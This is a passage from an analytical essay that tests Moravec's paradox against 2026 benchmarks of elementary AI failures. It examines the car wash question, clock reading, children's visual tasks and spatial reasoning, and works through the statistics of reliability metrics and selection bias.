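Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. The result would depend heavily on the sample, because there are plenty of tasks in all four combinations of easy and hard. These are his examples:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
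|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

AI researchers are most interested in football and web search. Football is a good challenge because people can play it, which proves that the skill can be learned, and a fast search engine is worth a lot of money. Nobody boasts of a program that measures brightness, and most serious researchers avoid trying to predict stock prices.

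A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell of the table, so that difficulty for people has no relation to difficulty for machines. Researchers discuss all 200 tasks in the football and web-search cells but only one in ten of the others. Each row and column then contains 110 discussed tasks, and the correlation among them is

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82

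Someone who knew only the discussed tasks would see a strong opposition that does not exist in the full set.

Collections of AI failures, such as Google's elementary prompts, have the same problem. In October 2025, for *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), students in a graduate AI course proposed questions that leading chatbots had failed to answer correctly, and the organisers kept 235.

A fairer sample would come from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the duties in a country's job descriptions. The testers would also need a measure of human difficulty that doesn't rely on intuition, such as error rates or hours of training, and they would have to name the model and the date. To find out whether the paradox can predict anything, they would have to write down its predictions before running the models.

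*CogToM* (2026) comes closer than most studies, though it covers only theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or perceive. For each type of task, it compares the models' average accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The two figures were close for most tasks, so the models tended to do well where the experts agreed. But in one cluster of tasks, the experts agreed on more than 90% of questions while the models averaged 30–80%. The models did worst on tasks about perception.

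The researchers see Moravec's paradox in that cluster, but the plot is better evidence for a weaker claim, that what is easy for humans is a useful though unreliable guide to what is easy for machines. Most of the points lie near the diagonal, which would not happen if human and machine difficulty were generally opposites. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of ease, because two experts can agree on the answer to a hard question.

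*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on dull tasks that economists give people in experiments on effort. Models scored 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but did badly at counting the zeros in a picture, which economists consider less demanding. These results fit Moravec's paradox, but the Sudoku result does not, because Sudoku is hard for people and the models struggled with it too.

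The paradox may also exaggerate the contrast because it doesn't account for how narrow the range of human ability is. Rare people gifted at mental arithmetic calculate perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person. Moravec's computer of 1991 was a million times faster than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception. Human calculators therefore span two orders of magnitude, while the computer's abilities relative to people span twelve. As a result, any given machine is far better or far worse than people at most tasks, and falls within the human range on only a few, such as chess in 1991.

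Sums could have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and so could pictures, even if machines did well on all the sums and badly on all the pictures while people did the opposite. Which tasks are easy for machines also changes as they improve. Moravec estimated that computing speed grew a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate, a machine would cross a hundredfold human range in about 13 years. But speed is a crude measure of difficulty, because a model that misreads a neon sign is making a mistake, not just reading slowly.

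### Evolutionary age against training data

Language models fit the simple version of the paradox badly. Almost everyone talks without effort, so talking should have been among the last things machines learned, but fluent chatbots arrived before robots that could tidy a kitchen. Erdil attributes this to language being a recent skill by evolutionary standards. His own measure, how much adults differ in a skill, fits less well. Adults differ far less in how fluently they speak than in how well they do mathematical research, yet models became fluent first. The amount of training data, which he allows as a second factor, explains the order more simply, because developers had an enormous quantity of text and far fewer worked examples of research.

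Common sense is a similar case. In 1991 Moravec grouped it with perception and described how a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Researchers on the Cyc project were then trying to supply the missing knowledge, and expected to need over 100 million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions. Language models have since picked up much of this knowledge from ordinary text, but not all of it, as the chatbots' answers to Weeraman's repair-shop question showed.

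Calculation was among GPT-3's worst subjects in 2020, even though arithmetic was the computer's greatest advantage on Moravec's scale. The computer running GPT-3 multiplied numbers almost perfectly, billions of times over, to predict the next token, but that token could still be the wrong answer to a sum. A rule about which tasks are easy for computers therefore does not apply to language models. Evolutionary age also does not help predict failures on questions like whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, because decimals are a recent invention that most adults nevertheless handle easily.

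Evolutionary age and training data often lead to the same forecast. Both suggest that AI would write essays early and fold laundry late, so those familiar examples cannot settle which is the better guide. More can be learned from cases where they disagree:

| Skill | Forecast from evolutionary age | Forecast from training data | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Late | Early | Sharp improvement around 2012–13 |
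| Everyday common sense | Late | Early | Models learned much of it from text, with gaps |
| Deciphering lost scripts | Early | Late | Some scripts remain unread |
| Senior management | Early | Late | Undecided |

Data is the better predictor in the first three rows, though the evidence is thin. Object recognition needed fast graphics chips as well as photographs. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, in the 1980s, before they had the hardware to use them, so Moravec was partly right about raw computing power. People can't read lost scripts either, and a few short inscriptions may not contain enough information for anyone to decipher them. Erdil expects a shortage of data to hold AI back in management, even though the skill is new and people vary widely in it.

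The number of examples also matters less than whether they contain the answer. The web is full of photographs, but few have captions that give the exact number of objects shown. This may be one reason none of the 38 models tested on *Blind-Spots-Bench* scored above 60% on fine-grained visual tasks such as counting.

### Infants' knowledge and household robots

Infants' abilities provide a sharper test of the evolutionary account. Developmental psychologists call the basic understanding that children show very early "core knowledge". One example is knowing that a toy still exists when a cloth covers it. If how long ago a skill evolved determines how hard it is for a model, models that read images should do worse on core knowledge than on skills people learn at school.

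*KidVis* (2026) tests related skills with ten kinds of visual task that its makers consider suitable for a six-year-old. The models did much worse than people, and larger models did not improve in proportion to their size. These results fit the evolutionary account only loosely, because six-year-olds have had years of practice, and a model may fail a picture question by misreading the picture even if it has learned what happens to hidden toys. Some of the errors also suggest that the models rely too much on learned facts, since they often described animal details that were biologically correct but absent from the picture.

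It is also unclear whether a machine needs a body to acquire this kind of understanding. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although having one would make this much easier.

Housework by robots remains the best example of the paradox. In 1991 Moravec expected general-purpose robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals sometime between 2000 and 2010. Moravec (1998) conceded that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. In January 2026 Narayanan was still asking whether people would get robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers.

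A shortage of computing power no longer explains the delay. Moravec thought that 10¹³ operations a second would be enough to emulate a whole brain. Erdil's estimate is 10 to 1,000 times higher, but he still considers a single H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, roughly equal to a brain. So McCarthy's doubt about raw power has held up well for housework. Training data is a more likely bottleneck, because people have put vast amounts of text on the web but have recorded very little of what their hands feel and do as they fold a shirt.

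Machines have done much better at driving, which also depends on seeing and moving. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan says such cars are already much safer than human drivers. He warns against taking comfort from the slow progress of other robots. People also used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012–13.

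## Testing tasks that most people find easy

How hard people find a task is only a rough guide to whether a model will fail it, so testers have to run models on easy tasks and count the mistakes. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues tested three families of models: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an international collaboration. The tasks included sums, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The researchers ranked the items by how hard people would find them, so a sum that needed more carrying ranked as harder.

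As expected, the models made more mistakes on harder items, but models that could solve some very hard items still got simple ones wrong. Zhou and colleagues found no range of items easy enough that a user could rely on either the model to be right or a human checker to catch its errors. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger and more heavily trained ones tended to give plausible wrong answers.

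Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the best models of late 2026 make far fewer elementary mistakes. A model that answers correctly 97 times in 100 looks nearly perfect if a tester asks each question once. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam, the test with the neon sign, to find the mistakes that remain.

### How the exam's questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues collected posts on X and Reddit in which users showed newly released models making elementary errors, then added public lists of failures and questions from elementary-level reasoning exams. This gave them 500 trial prompts. Many tested several skills at once, so the researchers could not tell from a wrong answer which skill was at fault. They therefore listed 23 narrow abilities and wrote new "seed" prompts, each testing only one.

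Reviewers then checked that each seed was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd in a model this capable. In May and June 2026, the researchers also ran each seed four times on each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong, and 321 seeds met all the requirements.

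The published exam's 544 prompts form 136 families, each built from one seed. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 families use images and 57 use only text. Some abilities count for much more than others. Thirteen families test whether a model can obey a restriction, such as leaving out something it would normally write. Only four test common sense about the physical world, and three test basic arithmetic. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data.

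### Best performance and reliability

The exam separates what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. It uses these measures:

| Measure | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | A correct answer to a prompt on a single attempt |
| pass@4 | At least one correct answer in four attempts at a prompt |
| pass^4 | Correct answers in all four attempts at a prompt |
| family pass@4 | The at-least-once rule, applied to a family instead of a single prompt |
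| family pass^4 | Correct answers in every attempt at all four prompts in a family |

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in three of four attempts. Its pass@1 on that prompt is 75%, its pass@4 is 100% because at least one attempt succeeded, and its pass^4 is zero because not all of them did. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^4 suits a company that sends a model's answers straight to its customers.

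Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the developers' leading models and their faster ones. The top five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4, averaging 85.8%. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost indistinguishable by their best attempts, with family pass@4 scores from 98.5% to 100%, but their reliability varied widely, with family pass^4 scores from 18.6% to 92.4%.

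A calculation helps to interpret the 85.8%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it gets four attempts in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%

This looks close to the actual result, as if the mistakes were nearly independent. But 88.5% applies to four attempts at one prompt. A family involves four attempts at each of four prompts, or 16 in all, and independent mistakes would leave only

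0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61.4%

of families without an error. The top five did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. An error rate of 3% means an average of 0.03 × 16 = 0.48 mistakes per family. Since only 14.2% of families contain a mistake, each of those must contain about 0.48 / 0.142 ≈ 3.4 on average. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra, using its own scores, gives 4.6.

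These figures are approximate, because 97% is the middle of the top five's range. They also don't show whether a model always gets one prompt in a family wrong or occasionally gets each of the four wrong. This matters because users can learn to avoid a prompt that always fails, but they can't anticipate occasional errors.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and argue that high scores on single attempts hide "substantial reliability deficits". However, any imperfect model that sometimes succeeds will have such a gap. If a model made independent mistakes at a rate of 3%, its gap would be about 39 percentage points, whereas the top five models average 14. These models are more consistent than expected from their single-attempt scores alone, but not consistent enough for work where every answer must be right.

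The perfect scores on family pass@4 also call for some caution, because one correct answer in several attempts is weak evidence that a model has an ability. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether an arrow points left or right, coin tosses would give the right answer at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

Rojas points out that small error rates add up when a model works through a long task by itself. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, a task of 23 steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds. This assumes that mistakes are independent, that nothing corrects them and that ordinary steps are as error-prone as the exam's prompts. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the researchers chose the seeds for their difficulty.

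### Why the failure rate does not describe everyday questions

A made-up example shows how much this kind of selection can raise the measured error rate. A tester writes 1,000 everyday questions. On 950 of them, every model makes a mistake once in 1,000 attempts, and on the other 50, once in five. The average error rate is 1.1%. The tester then tries each question 20 times and keeps only those with at least one mistake. About 19 of the 950 questions remain, along with 49 of the 50. The average error rate on the remaining questions is 14.5%, about 13 times the original rate, although the models have not changed.

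The size of the distortion in the real exam is unknown, partly because the mistake that qualified a seed may not recur in its variants. A family pass^4 of 85.8% therefore doesn't mean that a leading model is unreliable on 14% of simple tasks. The score works better for comparing models, although the five used to choose the seeds are at a disadvantage because the exam specifically targets their mistakes.

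As with Humanity's Last Exam, selection might also explain a little of the progress Google reports, because a seed could qualify through one unlucky attempt in 20.

The human raters' average of 90.8% is a single-attempt score, so it can't be compared with the models' family pass^4, which uses repeated attempts. Repeated attempts have no simple human equivalent, because someone who has solved a puzzle once will remember the answer, whereas a model in this kind of test starts afresh each time.

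The remaining failures are mostly visual. Rojas reports that perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so a model was about twice as likely to get an image prompt wrong as a text prompt. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason longer before answering helped much less with images than with text.

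### The car wash question

The best-known elementary failure of 2026 involves a text-only question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post by a user named Kevin. His prompt began, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and ended, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question closely resembles the repair-shop question that Weeraman had asked a few months earlier.

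In February 2026 Opper, a company whose software gives customers access to many models, asked 53 of them the question. The testers gave the models no background instructions and required them to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that, with one attempt each, 42 models chose to walk and 11 chose to drive.

felix089, who ran the test, then asked every model ten more times and reports in the post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that only five of the 11 successful models kept getting it right, so some of the 11 had passed by luck. GPT-5 correctly chose to drive in seven of its ten attempts. It therefore passes under pass@10, which requires at least one correct answer in ten, and fails under pass^10, which requires all ten to be correct. A model with this success rate would fail a single-attempt test three times in ten.

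One objection is that the question is ambiguous. People rarely ask something with an obvious answer, so a cooperative listener might look for a reading in which walking makes sense. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the speaker only wants to ask about prices. Opper's *The car wash is 5 minutes away, on foot* later tested a version that really is ambiguous, because it leaves out the wish to wash a car. Three of four models still recommended taking the car. GPT-5.4 reasonably recommended walking, but added that the main reason to drive would be to have the car washed.

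The original prompt does state the wish to wash the car, and the reasons models gave for walking don't suggest they had found a cleverer reading. When Opper's *I want to wash my car* polled 50 models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B explained that walking would save the trouble of finding a parking spot, so it probably wasn't assuming that the car was already at the car wash. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), DeepSeek called the question trickier than it sounds, then recommended walking unless the user had trouble doing so.

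*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigates what drives the mistake. The researchers gave seven models the car wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres, and two similar scenarios. They worded each in six ways, which made 18 prompts per model. To measure how strongly a model leaned towards an answer, they used a score in log-odds:

s = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A score of zero means the model gives the two answers equal probability, and a positive score means it favours walking. Six of the models favoured walking in all six versions of the car wash question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to +13.8 (about a million to one). Across all three scenarios, these six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. It scored −2.4, or about 11 to one in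 favour of driving, and got 16 of its 18 prompts right.

The researchers then changed parts of the prompt to see which ones affected the answer. Hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance shifted every model's answers towards driving. The goal of washing the car ought to settle the question, but changing it had smaller effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

They also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, for which a person can sensibly walk. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, its preference for driving would be the same at every distance, and a graph of its score would be flat. None of the seven graphs was flat. Each model's preference for walking changed with distance along an S-shaped curve, much as it did for the coffee shop, but the whole curve was lower:

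s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) − b

The reduction b was roughly constant for each model and ranged from 2.0 to 10.1. A reduction of 2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, and one of 10.1 by more than 20,000. The seven models had therefore taken the car wash into account, although *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes Gemini and DeepSeek as completely ignoring the need to bring the car. The models treated that need as one consideration to weigh against a short walk, when it should have overridden the distance.

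This applies to GPT-OSS-120B as well. It gave the right answer because its weighing favored driving, but its preference still depended on the distance. Someone who saw only its answers to the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the constraint.

Models also struggle with similar questions. *BrainBench*, a set of brainteasers from March 2026, has a category of questions that depend on an unstated physical requirement, and models averaged 40% on it. The paper argues that models know a car has to be present to be washed but fail to apply this knowledge, because walking is usually the right choice for a nearby destination. Surrounding instructions can also change a model's answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* describes the team's job-interview assistant, whose instructions included a step-by-step framework for answering. In a routine test, the assistant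 recommended driving, while every model tested on its own recommended walking.

Newer models do better, but inconsistently. In the poll of 50 models, 28 of the 44 that voted still chose to walk. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving, with GPT-5.4 Mini among those that got it wrong. Driving received about 36% of votes in the first poll and 35% in the second, up from 21% in the original test. Both polls mix new and old models, so they show how common the mistake is among available models rather than how the best ones perform. In a poll of four models on a 100-metre version, also titled *I want to wash my car*, three recommended driving, including GPT-5.5. Its answer was that driving such a short distance was a bit silly, but that the car was what needed washing.

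A right answer to the exact question is also weaker evidence of ability now than it was in February. Thousands of people have discussed it online, and a model trained on those discussions could have memorized that the answer is to drive. Testers need new questions with the same structure, like the unpublished families in Google's exam.

### Tests with human scores

A task is elementary if most people find it easy, which a tester can check by giving it to people. SimpleBench, which the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained and a collaborator released in 2024, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical events, social situations and misleading wording. In one, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg. The question is how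 many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

The expected answer is zero, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts the ice. The answer doesn't depend on how many cubes she added in the third minute, which can be calculated as 20 − 4 − 5 = 11, since four minutes at an average of five makes 20 cubes.

Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. The best model in the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7% in autumn 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025, which closed most of the gap. Nine people are too few to estimate the human average precisely, and they missed about one question in six, so not all of the questions are easy for everyone. When asked how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, for example, some people do the arithmetic and forget that the ice melts.

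*CogToM*, the test of theory of mind, has a more striking result but a weaker human comparison. It tested 22 models, released between July 2023 and late 2025, on 46 kinds of task. Most scores for understanding emotions and desires were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what someone else can perceive, the median was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The researchers moved the correct option through all four positions, so a habit of picking a particular letter cannot explain the result. Something about the wrong options seems to have led the models to choose them.

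The human figures come from 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI whom the researchers had trained as annotators. An expert then revised or discarded questions that caused disagreement. The students' agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well ordinary adults would do. The procedure also favoured GPT-5.1, which had written many of the questions and supplied answers that the expert compared with the students'.

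The models had to reply with a single letter, without first writing out their reasoning. The test is therefore a poor guide to current models that reason at length, but it fairly tests how models answer immediately. One task adapts an experiment by the psychologists Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, who showed toddlers an adult enjoying broccoli and disliking crackers. By 18 months, most children gave her the broccoli, even if they preferred crackers themselves. Models averaged about 60% on the written version, compared with about 95% on another task about people wanting different things.

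## Testing sight and spatial reasoning

Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. On many picture tests, though, a wrong answer by itself doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about what it saw.

### How a picture enters a language model

A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software turns each text token into one vector. The software typically shrinks a picture to a size the model accepts and cuts it into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors that also carry information about where each patch was. The language model receives these vectors and the text vectors in a single sequence and predicts its answer from both.

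The encoder can be tiny compared with the rest of the system. *Kimi K3*, the card describing a Chinese model from July 2026, lists 401 million parameters for the encoder and 2.8 trillion for the whole model, about 7,000 times as many. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, still about 260 times as many as the encoder has.

Details about position can disappear at several points. Suppose a picture shows a clock whose minute hand is 100 pixels long. In one minute the hand turns 6 degrees, so its tip moves

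100 × 6 × π / 180 ≈ 10.5 pixels

which is less than the width of a 14-pixel patch. The tip of a 60-pixel hour hand moves only about half a pixel. The difference between 3:10 and 3:11 is therefore a slight shift inside a few patches, and the encoder has to preserve it in their vectors. Halving the size of the picture halves the shift. Some systems also merge the vectors of neighbouring patches to save computation, which leaves less room for such details.

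Training affects what the encoder keeps. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions, and matching a picture to a caption like "an antique clock on a wall" doesn't require recording the angle of the hands. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found this kind of training left models blind to certain visual patterns. A model can also lose details later, when it writes out its reasoning and describes an exact angle in words.

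### Reading a clock

ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Alek Safar drew 36 clock faces, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds, and made five clocks from each. Of the 180 clocks, 37 show impossible times. For each clock, a model has to say whether the time is valid and, if so, what it is. It then has to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert the time to another time zone, for a total of 720 questions.

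Safar first tested five people and 11 models, including GPT-5. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, with a median error of three minutes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly, with a median error of an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would produce, because errors on a 12-hour dial range from zero to six hours.

When a model did read a clock correctly, it almost always answered the other three questions correctly too. So the models could do the arithmetic but had trouble reading the dial.

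Scores have since risen. The best model in the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length. R&D World gives the model's score as 50.1%, probably by mistake, because 91 of 180 clocks is 50.6% and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%.

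The rise from 13.3% to 50.6% somewhat overstates the progress, because the scoring seems to have changed. The early percentages match fractions of the 143 valid clocks, while the later ones match fractions of all 180 clocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which first scored 13.3%, has 18.9% on a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.4 several times, so 50.6% is probably too low for the best models of late 2026. In November, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to check whether an image generator's clocks were legible. Researchers are unlikely to choose models for this that they expect to misread half of all ordinary clocks. But the clocks were mostly ordinary wall and alarm clocks, so the choice is weak evidence about how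 well these models read ClockBench's stranger faces.

Accuracy depends heavily on the design of the clock face. In the first round, models correctly read only 3.2% of the clocks with Roman numerals. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suspected that training data contained too few clocks showing different times. They trained GPT-4.1 further on clock pictures, then tested it on different clocks to see whether it had learned to tell the time or only learned the patterns in its training set. The model improved, but there were limits to how well the skill carried over. Javier Conde, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that models need extensive training and testing on varied inputs. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *It's Time to Get It Right* (March 2026), found that models still had trouble with clocks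 in real-world settings.

### Visual tasks for children

People learn to tell the time at school. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more basic skills, such as following a line or spotting a matching shape. They took their task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, and discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 types.

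Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions. Here are some of their scores and those of two leading models from around the start of 2026, in per cent:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Solving mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Counting the blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Choosing the view of an object from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
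| Predicting the result of folding paper | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough, because 20 points on such a short test is only four questions and all the children came from a single school population. The adults' results on the full test are firmer evidence of a gap between models and people.

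In one question, winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the bins for the other two. In its written reasoning, the model described following each line "down" and "to the left", and it switched lines at a crossing.

Chen and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models translate pictures into language before reasoning about them, and lose whatever words cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge. This fits the tangled lines well, but it goes too far as a general account, because the patch vectors enter the model directly and the model doesn't have to describe them in words first. The written reasoning shows that words are a poor tool for tracing a line, but we can't tell from it whether the encoder had already lost the line.

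### Giving the same problem as an image, text and coordinates

To separate seeing from reasoning, a tester can keep a spatial problem the same and change how the model receives it. Suppose someone is standing at a well, W, and facing a tree, T. Is the barn, B, in front of them, behind them, to their left or to their right? The tester can draw the scene as a picture or type it as a grid:

```
.  .  .  B
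.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
T  .  .  W
```

Or the tester can give only coordinates, counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom: W is at (4, 1), T at (1, 1) and B at (4, 4). The direction from the well to the tree is then (−3, 0), and the direction from the well to the barn is (0, 3). Multiplying crosswise gives

(−3 × 3) − (0 × 0) = −9

A negative result means the barn is to the right, and a positive one would mean it is to the left. Most people get the answer by imagining themselves at the well.

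If a model solves the grid and coordinate versions but not the picture, it probably has trouble locating objects in the picture. If it fails all three, the picture can't be the only problem. The tester can also ask which column and row the barn is in. A model that reads the positions off the picture correctly but still answers "left" has made a reasoning error. The tester needs dozens of layouts, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

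Changing the form of a problem can also change its difficulty. When a problem gives coordinates, a model can use the formula above without imagining a viewpoint. A correct answer then shows that the model can solve the problem, but not that it can solve it the way people do.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues made this kind of comparison in SPACE, a set of 15 tasks based on psychologists' tests of spatial ability. They presented most tasks both as images and as grids of text characters. The scores below are for people and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on tasks where the two versions match closely. Guessing scores 25%.

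| Task | People, image | Claude, image | People, text | Claude, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding target objects or characters in a grid | 95 | 90.5 | 96 | 97 |
| Combining two grids of dots by a rule | 98 | 48 | 98 | 91.5 |
| Recalling the order in which blocks were tapped | 100 | 56.5 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Judging directions from another viewpoint | 80 | 21.8 | 75 | 50 |

Claude scored 91.5% on the dot-combining task in text, so it could clearly apply the rule. Its 48% score on the images came mainly from trouble seeing the dots or keeping track of them. Claude also struggled to judge directions from another viewpoint in both text and images, so trouble seeing explains only part of that failure. It did even worse on mazes, solving 2.2% as images and 10% as text, even though it could see the whole maze throughout.

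The two versions are harder to compare for mental rotation, which involves recognising a shape after it has been turned, because the image version uses 3D shapes, while the text version uses flat ones and allows only certain rotations. People scored 78.5% on the images and 90% on the text, while GPT-4o scored 33.3% and 41.9%. GPT-4o was far behind people even on the easier text version, so poor sight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its scores differed more between versions in simple geometry. When matching the angle between two lines, GPT-4o scored 26.5% with images and 66.5% with text, but people also found the text version easier, scoring 98% instead of 82%.

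SPACE tests navigation with a video tour of one of ten virtual environments. Afterwards the model has to judge directions and distances between landmarks and choose the correct map. It also has to retrace the route and, in a separate task, find a shortcut. The score for these two tasks takes account of detours:

score = shortest distance / distance travelled

with zero for not arriving. A model that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary therefore earns 50%. With first-person views, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% for retracing routes. With a map drawn in text characters, it averaged 27.5%.

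These results are out of date, because all the models in SPACE date from 2024 or earlier. In *BabyVision*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7% on questions about how objects look from another side. This suggests that models had improved at imagining objects by the start of 2026, though the questions differ from those in SPACE. *BabyVision* doesn't test whether models can find their way around an environment after a tour, so it doesn't show whether navigation has improved.

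### Whether picture tests are unfair to models

In some of these results, a model loses marks because of the format of its input, as a blind candidate would on a printed exam. An examiner would give that candidate the questions in braille before judging their reasoning. Similarly, Claude's 48% on the dot grids is a bad measure of its reasoning, and its 91.5% on the text version is a better one.

Text can be unfair to people too. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced map images with grids of characters, people's scores for choosing the correct map fell from 100% to 66.7%, while Claude's rose from 30% to 51.7%. A fairer comparison lets each side use its best format:

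| Navigation task | People, best format | Best model, best format |
|---|---|---|
| Judging directions | 82.9 | 32.5 |
| Judging distances | 83.2 | 40.2 |
| Choosing the correct map | 100 | 51.7 |

The gap remains on all three tasks, so the format can't explain it. To check whether the models could understand the inputs, the researchers also gave them non-spatial tasks using the same inputs, and the models did well.

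The models can interpret some pictures. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. However, they also cite a study in which a model scored 42.9% without seeing the pictures, presumably by working out some answers from the text alone, so the high score is weaker evidence of sight than it looks.

Whether a text or image format is fair depends on the claim being tested. A text version is the right test of whether a model can plan a route from a list of streets. But if a company wants a model to read pressure gauges from photographs, the test should use photographs, because a good score on typed-out readings wouldn't show that the model can read the gauge.

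### What reasoning, tools and training repair

Longer reasoning helped only slightly on *BabyVision*. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering scored 22.2%, compared with 19.5% for the version that answers directly. The reasoning version did better at spotting fine differences but slightly worse on spatial tasks. On ClockBench's later leaderboard, reasoning seems to have lowered scores. The direct version of Qwen3-VL read 39.4% of the clocks and the reasoning version only 14.4%, while GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% at high reasoning effort. Perhaps reasoning led the models to replace correct initial answers with wrong ones. However, a model set to high reasoning effort later reached 50.6%.

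Tools can make up for poor sight. A model that can write and run code can enlarge part of a picture, count patches of colour or measure an angle. If a program finds the tip of a minute hand 87 pixels to the right of the clock's centre and 50 pixels above it, the angle from 12 o'clock is

arctan(87 / 50) ≈ 60°

A minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, so a hand 60 degrees clockwise from 12 shows 10 minutes past the hour. The model still has to identify the minute hand and find its tip, or write code that can.

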